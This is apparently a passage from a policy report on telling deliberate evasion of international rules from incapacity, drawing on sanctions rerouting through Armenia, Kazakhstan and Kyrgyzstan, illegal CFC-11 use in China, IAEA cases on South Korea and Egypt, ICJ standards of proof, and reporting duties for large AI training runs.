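After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned the export of many goods to Russia. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, looked for signs that these goods were reaching Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. The three countries are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross from them into Russia with few checks.

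Exports to Armenia might have risen for innocent reasons, such as the arrival of many Russians in 2022. The researchers therefore combined three comparisons, using monthly data for 2017 to 2022: trade before and after the sanctions, exports to the three countries and to the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods and other goods. Newcomers who needed furniture and phones would raise imports in general, and a worldwide shortage would affect sanctioned goods everywhere. Neither would explain why exports of sanctioned goods in particular grew faster to these three countries.

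They did grow faster, by about a third relative to other goods. The researchers found no such difference before the war, and essentially none for Georgia, which borders Russia and received many Russian migrants but is outside the customs union.

The study's figures also allow a rough version of the concentration test. From March to December 2022, EU and UK exports to the three countries were $5.1 billion above their average for the same months of 2017–2021. Sanctioned products made up 41% of the product codes (2,182 of 5,369) but 78% of the increase ($4.0 billion). The concentration, which is the ratio of the second share to the first, is 1.9. This suggests that somebody was picking out the goods that Russia could no longer buy directly.

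But sanctioned goods already dominated Europe's trade with Russia. They made up $42.9 billion of the $53.9 billion fall in direct exports, or 80%. Measured against that share, the concentration is 0.98, meaning the extra shipments contained about the same share of sanctioned goods as the trade they partly replaced. That trade is probably the better baseline, because traders were serving existing customers. This result doesn't contradict the finding that sanctioned goods grew faster, which compares each product with its own past sales to the three countries.

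The sanctions list included goods with little strategic value, such as ski suits, alongside weapons and semiconductors. Chupilkin and colleagues separated luxury goods from industrial goods and from dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Converted from the study's logarithms into percentages, the extra growth in European exports to the three countries was 18% for luxury goods, 40% for dual-use goods and 57% for industrial goods. The difference was sharper in the three countries' exports to Russia. Relative to unsanctioned goods, exports of dual-use goods grew by a factor of about 2.4 and those of industrial goods by about 2.2, while luxury goods showed no extra growth.

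This pattern is what we would expect if Russia's government were directing the trade toward its war effort, but prices could also explain it. The average price per unit of dual-use and industrial goods going from the three countries to Russia rose steeply compared with unsanctioned goods, while that of luxury goods fell. Part of the change may reflect a different mix of products. Still, traders would have had good reason to switch from luxury goods to dual-use and industrial goods without any direction from the Russian government.

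Some of the most heavily rerouted products had no obvious strategic value. For water sports equipment, the rise in exports to the three countries was more than 80% as large as the fall in direct exports to Russia. The figure was about 55% for porcelain tableware and roughly 10% for sanctioned goods as a whole. The researchers found that rerouting was more common for durable consumer goods, and suggest that well-off Russians were willing to pay enough to cover the middlemen's costs.

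Rerouting depended on ease as well as profit. It was weaker for goods that usually depend on letters of credit, in which banks guarantee payment and have to check the customers. Breaches can therefore cluster where checks are weakest, and inspectors could mistake this pattern for a deliberate choice of targets.

### What the transit countries knew

The three transit countries were neutral, so they didn't break a promise of their own by letting the goods through. Toleration is the closest of the four explanations, since their governments almost certainly noticed the trade. The additional imports from Western countries were equivalent to 8 to 11% of GDP in Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic. *Under the Radar* (2023), a research paper on Russia's neighbors, concludes that countries in Central Asia and the South Caucasus "probably participate" in evasion by both legal and informal routes.

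*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024), a later version of the trade study, complicates this. It compared European export records with the destinations' import records, as Fisman and Wei had done for Hong Kong and China. For some engine parts, Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic recorded receiving 95% of the exports in 2021, but only 17% in 2022. Across all goods, about half of the abnormal trade in 2022 and 2023 seems never to have reached its stated destination, most likely because it stayed in Russia on the way.

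Armenian customs officers can't stop goods that never reach Armenia. Armenia could have noticed the missing goods by comparing its import figures with Europe's export figures, but so could the EU, which had left the route open. Until February 2023, exporters could legally send dual-use goods across Russia to a third country. After the EU restricted this, losses of dual-use goods fell relative to losses of unsanctioned goods, but they didn't end. Some of what looked like toleration by Russia's neighbors was therefore a gap in the sanctions.

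The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* relays a report that shipments of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025. According to the report, the customs union removes border inspections between its members, so Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would have to set up special checks to stop the goods. We therefore can't tell from inaction alone whether they are unwilling or poorly equipped.

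### A banned gas in cheap insulation

Violations can also be concentrated on something with no strategic value. CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only half as fast after 2012 as in the previous decade. It estimated that emissions rose from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. The measurements came from remote sites that sample the air for many gases, whether or not anyone suspects a violation, so they avoid much of the search bias that affects inspections. No other long-lived gas showed as large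 and lasting a change.

Montzka and colleagues had to rule out innocent causes. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the estimated increase. But the difference in CFC-11 levels between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres also grew by 50%, and it didn't grow in any simulation that held emissions constant. Old foam also leaks the gas slowly, but the share leaking each year would have had to double in 15 years to explain the measurements, which they considered improbable. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

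Measurements at an observatory in Hawaii gave a clue to where the additional CFC-11 was coming from. Every autumn since 2009, two industrial gases common in air from eastern Asia had risen and fallen together there, and after 2012 CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. In 2019, a team led by Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern mainland China, but researchers have not located the source of the rest.

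*Blowing It* (2018), by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported evidence that 18 foam makers in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11. EIA's investigators had asked 21 companies, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018). CFC-11 appealed to the foam makers because it was cheaper; Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”* reported that the legal substitute cost about $150 a tonne more.

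That price difference is good evidence that Beijing didn't order the violations. Later estimates of unreported production worldwide range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. At $150 a tonne, foam makers together would have saved roughly $4 million to $15 million a year. Even with the producers' profits added, the total would have been trivial for the Chinese government, which risked a treaty and its reputation. For a small foam company, the saving could easily have been worth the risk. Private evasion is the most natural explanation, although it doesn't explain why nobody stopped it.

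### Why the foam makers got away with it

Some local officials seem to have helped. According to Cooling Post, one company said local officers warned it before inspections. PlasticsToday reported that the legal substitute was on hand "just for show" when inspectors came. If these accounts are accurate, local officials tolerated the violations, much as with the false emissions figures in Hebei and Shandong.

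The national government knew about illegal production but may not have known how much there was. From 2010 to mid-2018, the authorities uncovered 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes of it, according to official figures in China Daily. The extra emissions from eastern China were probably at least 5,000 tonnes in a single year. Dialogue Earth reported that environment ministry officials nevertheless denied there was a regulatory vacuum and pointed to the monitoring systems already in place.

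The UN's environment agency called for decisive action but emphasized close collaboration with China, and UNEP (2018) described an "ongoing dialogue" with all the treaty's members. The first inspections after the EIA report found little. Chinese authorities investigated 19 foam companies, found no CFC use at 12, detected CFC-11 at one and kept six under investigation, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. The companies may have cleared out their stocks after the publicity or received another warning. They might also have exaggerated to undercover investigators, but laboratory tests that EIA later commissioned confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from some of them.

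A wider search had similar results. In the second half of 2018, the ministry checked 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in raw materials at 10 of them, China Daily reported. The ministry also destroyed two illegal production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas. When China brought the crackdown's first criminal case, EIA objected that the production sites found so far could not account for the estimated output.

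Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 and returned to roughly their 2008–2012 level. Emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017, which accounts for about 60% of the global decline, with a wide margin of error. These declines suggest that the crackdown was more than a show for foreign critics, though the ministry's count alone might have given that impression. Many producers and users probably stopped because they feared an inspection, and they would not appear in that count.

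Some of the decline may have begun before the scandal. In eastern China, emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 did, which suggests production was already dropping in 2017 and 2018. The ministry also published a document stressing strict controls in January 2018, four months before the atmospheric study came out.

Such a rapid fall is hard to reconcile with a lasting inability to enforce the ban. But it doesn't show that China could have enforced the ban all along and chose not to, because the ministry also had to improve its tools. Officers who can't test a barrel's contents have to rely on its label. China's own report to the treaty's members, published by UNEP, describes new standards for detecting CFC-11 in foam and its ingredients, including a method for portable equipment. By September 2019, 370 local enforcement officers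 had attended training in policy, inspection and the use of the equipment.

Most likely, companies cheated to save a little money, some local officials protected them, and the national ministry lacked good tests and didn't look very hard until other countries were watching. The ministry may not have looked hard because it tolerated the cheating or because it didn't grasp the scale of the problem, and we can't tell which from the emissions data.

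Enforcement seems to have been less thorough for carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11. Eastern China still emitted about 7,600 tonnes of it a year in 2021 and 2022, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*. Carbon tetrachloride is still legal as an ingredient for making other chemicals, and the study identifies machinery and chemical manufacturing as possible sources, so these emissions don't show that anyone has resumed producing CFC-11.

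## Weighing the evidence together and reaching a finding

Any one of the four signatures can have a cause other than deliberate evasion. Saddam closed his palaces partly to stay alive, and the Chinese foam makers chose a banned gas because it was cheap. A state that shows all four signatures is harder to excuse, so inspectors at the undeclared hall will want to combine them. But they have to check that they have four separate pieces of evidence and haven't counted one piece several times.

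### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule handles several observations by multiplying their likelihood ratios. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured these ratios for undeclared data halls. Suppose incapacity starts out four times as likely as deliberate evasion. The state then refuses a visit (a ratio of 3), turns out to have hidden the hall with unusual skill (4), makes errors that mostly favor itself (2) and breaks the rules mostly on its most valuable chips (3). If the signatures are independent, the odds of evasion against incapacity become

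1/4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 18,

or 18 to 1, a probability of 95%.

Two signatures are independent if, once we know whether a state is evading, seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing the other. Signatures often aren't independent, because they can share a cause. A secretive security service, for example, may turn away visitors and disguise its buildings whatever is inside them. Suppose that of 100 incapable states, 20 refuse visits and 10 conceal skillfully. We would expect two states to do both if the habits were unrelated, but eight might if security services cause most of the refusals and concealment.

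Of 100 evaders, suppose 60 refuse, 40 conceal skillfully and 24 do both. The ratio for the pair is then 24/8 = 3, not 24/2 = 12. The refusal alone already had a ratio of 3, so the concealment adds nothing. The odds are now

1/4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 4.5,

or 82%. The chance that the state is merely incapable has risen from about one in 19 to nearly one in five. (A shared cause can also strengthen the case. If evading leaders usually order both the refusal and the concealment, more than 24 evaders will do both.)

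Inspectors can look for shared causes by finding out who was responsible for each signature. If the office that refused the visit also rented the hall under a false name, the two acts probably share a cause. If the army refused the visit and customs supplied the wrong figures, the two are more likely to be independent.

The signatures that inspectors looked for and didn't find also count, and an analyst who lists only the suspicious findings will miss this evidence. Suppose errors favor the state in 80% of evaders and 40% of incapable states, which gives the ratio of 2. If the errors turn out to be balanced, which happens in 20% of evaders and 60% of incapable states, the ratio is one third, and the 82% probability of evasion falls to 43%.

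A bigger problem is that all these figures leave out private evasion and toleration. We can include them by using the mix of causes and the refusal rates from the earlier example of 100 undeclared halls. Smugglers also forge papers, understate their imports and prefer valuable chips, so we assume the other three signatures are as common under private evasion and toleration as under deliberate evasion. Even if all four signatures are independent, the probability of deliberate evasion is only about 30%. Private evasion is just as likely, toleration is at 39%, and incapacity is below 2%. The signatures nearly rule out incapacity, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the leadership was responsible.

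### Seven cases before the IAEA's Board

No international body calculates findings this way. The IAEA has the longest record of deciding when a breach of reporting rules is serious. Its inspectors report noncompliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether the facts amount to noncompliance and, if so, must tell the UN Security Council. Neither the agency's statute nor its safeguards agreements define "noncompliance".

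In *Defining Noncompliance* (2009), John Carlson, who ran Australia's nuclear safeguards office, proposed factors that the Board should consider. He compared five states that the Board had found in noncompliance with two that it had not.

| State | Evidence of diversion or a weapons purpose | Possible weapons-related elements | Undeclared production of fissile material | Intention to scale up production | Obstruction of safeguards | Found in noncompliance |
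|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | Yes | Planned | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Iraq | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| North Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Libya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Iran | Under investigation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Egypt | No | No | Yes, with a qualification | No | No | No |

Fissile material here means separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. All seven states are marked "yes" for producing it without declaring it, so this factor doesn't distinguish the two groups. Egypt's "yes" is generous, because Egypt irradiated and dissolved tiny amounts of uranium and thorium but never separated any material that could fuel a bomb.

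The intention to scale up production appears in all five noncompliance cases and in neither of the other two. Obstruction appears in only three of the five. Libya is marked "no" for obstruction, even though it had worked on enrichment in secret for more than a decade, because it had decided to confess by the time inspectors arrived. Obstruction is therefore a poor test of noncompliance once a state has decided to confess.

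Seven cases are too few to support a strong conclusion. Five "yes" marks assigned at random to the seven states would match the Board's five findings one time in 21. A common correction for small samples adds two imaginary cases to each group, one with the factor and one without it. The ratio for scaling up is then (6/7)/(1/4), or about 3.4, and the ratio for obstruction is about 2.3. Changing South Korea's entry for obstruction to "yes" would lower the obstruction ratio to 1.1.

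Carlson also drew up the table after the Board had decided all seven cases. The factors grew out of suggestions Australia made during the Board's discussions of South Korea and Egypt, so they may partly describe the arguments that won. At best, the table shows what the Board treated as serious, not which states evaded deliberately, because "intention to scale up" is itself a judgment about motive.

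The later case of Syria is a small test of both factors. In 2011 the Board found Syria in noncompliance over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. The case fits both factors, because Syria had refused access to several related sites and a reactor can make large amounts of plutonium.

### South Korea's laser experiments

In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at its atomic energy research institute had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. They had made only 200 milligrams, but enriched some of it to 77%. The government said it had discovered the experiments that June. South Korea made the disclosure in its first declaration under an Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires broader declarations and gives inspectors wider access.

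The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes several other undeclared activities. In the 1980s, scientists made about 154 kg of uranium metal. In 1982, they ran a plutonium separation experiment on fuel containing about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of what the IAEA treats as enough for a weapon. South Korea's inventory for May 31, 1982 listed the fuel as still in the reactor, although the scientists had already dissolved it. A year later, South Korea reported it as discarded fuel that had never been irradiated.

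Before the disclosure, South Korea looked like an evader. In 1997, inspectors' samples from the reactor site contained particles containing plutonium. When the IAEA asked about this in 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation work. It refused requests to visit the laser center in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but didn't allow them to take samples, and it still said that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material.

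Carlson's table nevertheless has a "no" for obstruction. This is defensible as a legal description, because the IAEA had asked for the two refused visits as a voluntary "transparency measure" and South Korea cooperated actively after its disclosure. But for anyone judging motive, two refusals and a false assurance about the laboratory in question are obstruction. A table of yes-or-no answers can't show that South Korea's behavior changed.

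South Korea said its government had neither known of nor authorized the experiments. It told inspectors that only the institute's president had approved the laser work, which involved about 14 scientists. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the institute didn't inform the science ministry until late June 2004, and seems to have thought the amount was small enough to conceal. If so, this was close to private evasion, though by a research institute rather than a smuggler. It is less clear what officials knew when they refused the two visits. They may have trusted the institute's assurances, or someone in government may have known more.

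The Board adopted no resolution. In a summary published by the IAEA (2004), its chair called the failures a "serious concern" but noted the small quantities, the corrective action and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. By 2007 the agency had concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

### Egypt's unreported uranium

The Egyptian case began in 2004, when IAEA staff noticed scientific publications describing nuclear work that Egypt had not declared. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kg of a uranium compound, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds, some fuel rods containing enriched uranium, and a pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium that it never completed. According to the Arms Control Association's news article *IAEA*, Egypt irradiated small amounts of uranium in 16 experiments between 1990 and 2003.

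Egypt said it had misunderstood its obligations. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general and himself an Egyptian, blamed poor oversight, "sloppiness and neglect". *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) relates his description of a run-down research center with rooms that nobody had opened in a decade and costly equipment that nobody had used. ElBaradei heard that the Egyptians were embarrassed and had tried to delay the first inspection so they could clean the place up. Speaking of a later dispute, Olli Heinonen, a senior safeguards official, accused the Egyptians of "cheating, lying, threatening".

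The best evidence for incapacity came later. Egypt's regulator had told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the authority to control all nuclear material in the country. A presidential decree strengthened the regulator in 2006, according to Al Arabiya's *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt*, and it then searched the whole country. It found more unreported items, including depleted uranium, which is useful for radiation shielding. Egypt had little reason to hide depleted uranium, so the failure to report it points to incapacity, as with the obsolete chips.

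The search didn't explain the particles of highly enriched uranium that inspectors found at the same research center in 2007 and 2008. Egypt thought the particles had arrived on contaminated transport containers, but the IAEA had still not identified their source when it issued its report for 2008. The Board never found Egypt in noncompliance.

### Goldschmidt and Carlson on politics and judgment

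Pierre Goldschmidt (2009), who led the IAEA's safeguards department when both cases began, argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that both states were clearly in noncompliance and that politics helped them escape a finding by the Board. South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear program, and the Board had not yet ruled on Iran's much worse violations. Finding South Korea in noncompliance before Iran would have been embarrassing. In Egypt's case, the Board had the South Korean precedent to follow and probably didn't want to put Egypt in the same category as Iran.

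Findlay's history supports part of this. US officials disagreed about South Korea, and some were eager to keep an ally from being treated like Iran. South Korea reportedly lobbied hard in Washington, and the US ambassador told the Board that the violation wasn't worth reporting to the Security Council.

Goldschmidt also objected to the official reasons. He didn't accept the small quantities as an excuse, since some of the amounts in Iran's undeclared experiments were small too. He proposed that the Board treat any special report on a state as a report of noncompliance unless the report said otherwise. The consequences of noncompliance could still vary. In 2004 the Board reported Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only" while praising its cooperation, and Libya faced no new penalty.

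Carlson called this approach rigid. He replied that the statute requires the Board to exercise judgment, and that "judgment does not necessarily entail politicization". He argued that if every breach counted as noncompliance, the Security Council would receive cases with no bearing on peace and security, and the finding would lose its force. Carlson wanted agreed guidelines to keep the Board consistent. He conceded that Iran had clearly been in noncompliance in 2003, and that worry about the consequences had delayed the finding.

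Goldschmidt and Carlson disagree less about motive than it first appears. Goldschmidt wrote that neither South Korea nor Egypt showed military involvement or a systematic effort to evade safeguards. In a second article, *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, Goldschmidt (2009) said there was no ground for concluding that Egypt's failures were deliberate. He still wanted a noncompliance finding because he thought a long series of serious reporting failures was enough to justify one. Carlson wanted the finding to address the danger as well.

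Goldschmidt's separation of the breach from the penalty seems the better design for a compute agreement. Inspectors could record that a hall with 4,000 chips was missing from the declaration without claiming to know why. That would also make it harder for powerful friends to erase the breach. Carlson's objection still applies to minor breaches, but an agreement could meet it by letting inspectors handle omissions below a set size themselves.

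The IAEA has moved partly in this direction. Since 2003 its staff have felt free to describe a state's breaches without using the word "noncompliance", leaving that judgment to the Board. They also distinguish degrees of confidence. In 2008 they defined a state's account as "consistent" when it agreed with all the information they had, and "not inconsistent" when they had too little information to confirm it but no credible information that contradicted it. Inspectors could describe the ministry's explanation for the hall in the same terms.

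### Who has to prove what

International fact-finders commonly use the balance of probabilities, a standard that requires an explanation to be more likely than not. Carlson favored it for nuclear safeguards because a higher standard would prevent timely warning. A state with something incriminating at a site would probably refuse access and argue about the refusal, so inspectors would almost never catch it with a weapon.

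Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the Board can report a state if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces this rule to negotiators who thought inspectors would rarely be able to prove diversion. Inspectors first show that the state left material or an activity out of its declaration and that the omission matters. The state then has to show that its purpose was peaceful. The Board must give it every reasonable opportunity to do so, and inspectors should investigate any reasonable explanation before rejecting it.

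This is a sensible answer to obstruction, because a state can't avoid a finding by denying access. If it has a genuine reason to restrict access, such as a safety problem, it has to help find another way to settle the question, as it would under managed access.

But shifting the burden of proof is hard on incapable states. The ministry with nine people may not be able to show what the 4,000 chips did last year because nobody kept the logs. If half of honest states couldn't produce such records, a strict inability-to-verify rule would catch that half. Carlson notes that insufficient training, weak regulatory independence and a poor safeguards culture were evident in South Korea and Egypt. A finding under this rule should therefore state only that inspectors could not verify the declaration. An agreement should also provide the state with help rebuilding its records before the deadline.

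### What judges infer from a pattern

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has had to decide what a government knew or intended when that government controlled the evidence. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 sailors. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. The court held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines or shift the burden of proof. But because such control can make direct evidence impossible to get, the court allowed the other side to rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt.

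The court then looked for facts that pointed to the same conclusion. Albania had been watching the channel closely. Naval experts visited the coast, tested what lookouts could see and hear, and concluded that the lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines there. The court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, without deciding who had laid the mines. Similarly, even if inspectors can't show who ordered the hall, they may be able to show that the state utility must have noticed that a supposed cold-storage warehouse with no freezers was drawing four megawatts. They would still have to find out whether the utility told anyone in government.

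Proving intent is harder. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice said in 2007 that a pattern of acts could prove genocidal intent only if nothing else could explain the pattern. It found that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica but would not infer the same intent from the wider pattern of atrocities. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish the genocide, not for committing it.

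On November 19, 2026, the ICJ for the first time held a state responsible for committing genocide, ruling against Myanmar by nine votes to six (Amos, 2026, *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD*). The judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026), lists selective targeting and the systematic nature and scale of the conduct among the factors relevant to intent. The court also considered whether other inferences could explain what Myanmar did.

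Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, points out that the judges agreed genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but need not be the only intent. A state may also have wanted to drive people out or punish them. An alternative explanation defeats the inference only if the evidence supports it and it excludes genocidal intent. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the court's new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

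Undeclared chips are far less serious, but the distinction is useful for them too. A state may close an army site to protect military secrets, but that doesn't clear the state, because the site could also hold undeclared chips. Cohen and Shany's worry applies here as well. Toleration and deliberate evasion can leave the same pattern, and a body that relaxes its test for intent will confuse them more often.

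Courts don't express these standards as percentages, but the illustrative figures show how much the choice of standard matters. If evasion and incapacity are the only explanations considered, an 82% probability of evasion meets the balance of probabilities, but the remaining 18% chance of an innocent explanation surely leaves reasonable doubt. When private evasion and toleration are also considered, the probability of deliberate evasion falls to 30%, which meets neither standard.

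### The costs of being wrong

The right threshold also depends on what happens after the finding. Let p be the probability of deliberate evasion, F the harm a response would do to a state that isn't deliberately evading, and M the harm it would prevent if the state is. The response is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose an extra inspection would do 1 unit of harm to a wrongly suspected state and prevent 9 units of harm by an evading state. The inspection is then worthwhile if the probability of deliberate evasion is above 10%. If cutting off chip sales would do four times as much harm in a mistaken case as it would prevent in a correct one, the threshold is 80%. At a probability of 30%, inspectors should carry out the extra inspection, but chip sales should continue.

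Either mistake can do harm beyond the case itself. At the extreme, a false accusation can help lead to war, as it did in Iraq. A missed violation can weaken later cases. Goldschmidt complained that Iran had exploited inconsistencies in how the IAEA treated different states. Reversible measures, such as sealing the hall for 30 days, reduce the harm of a mistake while inspectors collect more evidence.

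The formula assumes that the people deciding care about everyone's losses. Governments on a board also weigh their alliances, as the South Korean case showed, so they should agree on thresholds before they know which state will be accused.

### Evaders can read the tests

Publishing the tests makes findings more predictable, but it also shows evaders what to avoid. Goldschmidt saw this danger in the Egyptian case. If published research excused a failure to declare, a state with a secret program could publish something about its experiments somewhere and later call the omission a minor oversight. Similarly, leniency toward states that confess encourages honest disclosure, but an evader can admit to a small violation to hide a larger one, as Iraq did in the early 1990s.

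Some of the signatures are easy to fake. An evader with 11 understatements among 12 registry errors, as in the earlier example, could add five harmless overstatements. Under the sign test, the probability of a split at least that lopsided arising by chance would rise from 0.3% to about 17%, so the pattern would no longer look unusual. Inspectors could respond by comparing the sizes of the errors, since five overstatements of two chips each don't offset a missing hall of 4,000.

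Keeping everything secret would be worse, because honest states wouldn't know how to comply and accused states couldn't answer the case against them. An agreement could state publicly what counts as a breach, what evidence will clear a state, and who decides. Inspectors could keep secret which sites they will visit next and which records they will compare.

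## Unreported training runs

A hidden training run is harder to find than a hidden building because the run ends, while chips stay where their owner puts them. Inspectors who have counted every chip in a country may still not know what those chips computed months earlier. Before they can say whether a state concealed a run or failed to notice it, they have to establish who was required to report it.

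### What developers must report today

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest reporting duty. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train it (European Commission guidelines, 2025). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). The notification includes the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). The Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

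The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also make a developer withdraw a model. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)), but not the duty to report large training runs. The Commission says the AI Office will try technical discussions with developers first and use its formal powers if those fail.

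The AI Office can only use these powers on models it knows about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. The next US administration revoked the country's 2023 reporting order in January 2025, and Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. The AI Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). However, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the policy group Pour Demain that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate.

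The European duty to notify falls on companies. A company that fails to notify may have made an honest mistake or may be evading the rule on its own, but in neither case has a government broken a promise. A government can evade only a reporting duty that binds it, and so far such duties exist only in proposals.

### What treaty proposals would add

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

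Under the draft, each state would report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, as would using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. States would also register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) and update the register at least every 90 days.

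These thresholds are far below the European one. If each chip ran at 40% of 10^15 operations per second, the 4,000 chips in the undeclared hall would reach the EU's threshold in 72 days. They would reach the draft treaty's ban in a week and its reporting threshold in less than two hours.

The reporting threshold affects how suspicious a missed report is. Few organizations can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, and those that can have lawyers to keep track of the rules. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so a threshold that low would also cover university laboratories and small companies. Many of them would forget to report or never hear of the rule, so a missing report would be weak evidence that anyone meant to hide the run.

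Other proposals are narrower. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They distinguish three jobs for inspectors: checking that declared work is what the operator claims, accounting for all computing at known data centers, and making sure there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a US–Chinese agreement that would require advance notice of large runs without limiting their size. This would require less of both countries, but Daley notes that a country expecting a decisive lead would still have little reason to join.

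### Honest ways to miss a report

Developers can disagree in good faith about which computation counts. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the EU total covers computation that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a run that fails, discards the result and trains the final model with 8 × 10^24. If the failed run counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. The developer could reasonably argue that the discarded run contributed nothing to the final model, but that argument is weaker if the engineers started the final run from a saved copy of the failed model.

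The European Commission's guidelines can't fully settle such disputes, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Several teams may each know only part of the total. For example, one team might use 7 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training, another 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data (training examples written by an AI model), and a third 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, which adapts the model to particular tasks. Each figure is below the European threshold, but their sum, 1.05 × 10^25, is above it. The draft treaty would apparently count only 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because it covers any process that adjusts the parameters, which includes fine-tuning but not generating data.

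Without a rule for counting operations, two honest engineers could report totals for the same training run that differ by a factor of two. This is because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. Under the draft treaty, the total is either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Engineers may also plan a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and extend it because the model is still improving. With 20,000 chips, they would pass 10^25 FLOP about two weeks after starting. They could then perform almost another 10^25 FLOP and still notify the Commission by the EU's deadline. Under a treaty that requires advance notice, the same extension would be a breach as soon as the run crossed the threshold.

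Finally, the regulator may have no data. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but they omit companies' private clusters and don't show what one customer does across several providers. A ministry that relies on them could miss a large private run even if nobody lied to it.

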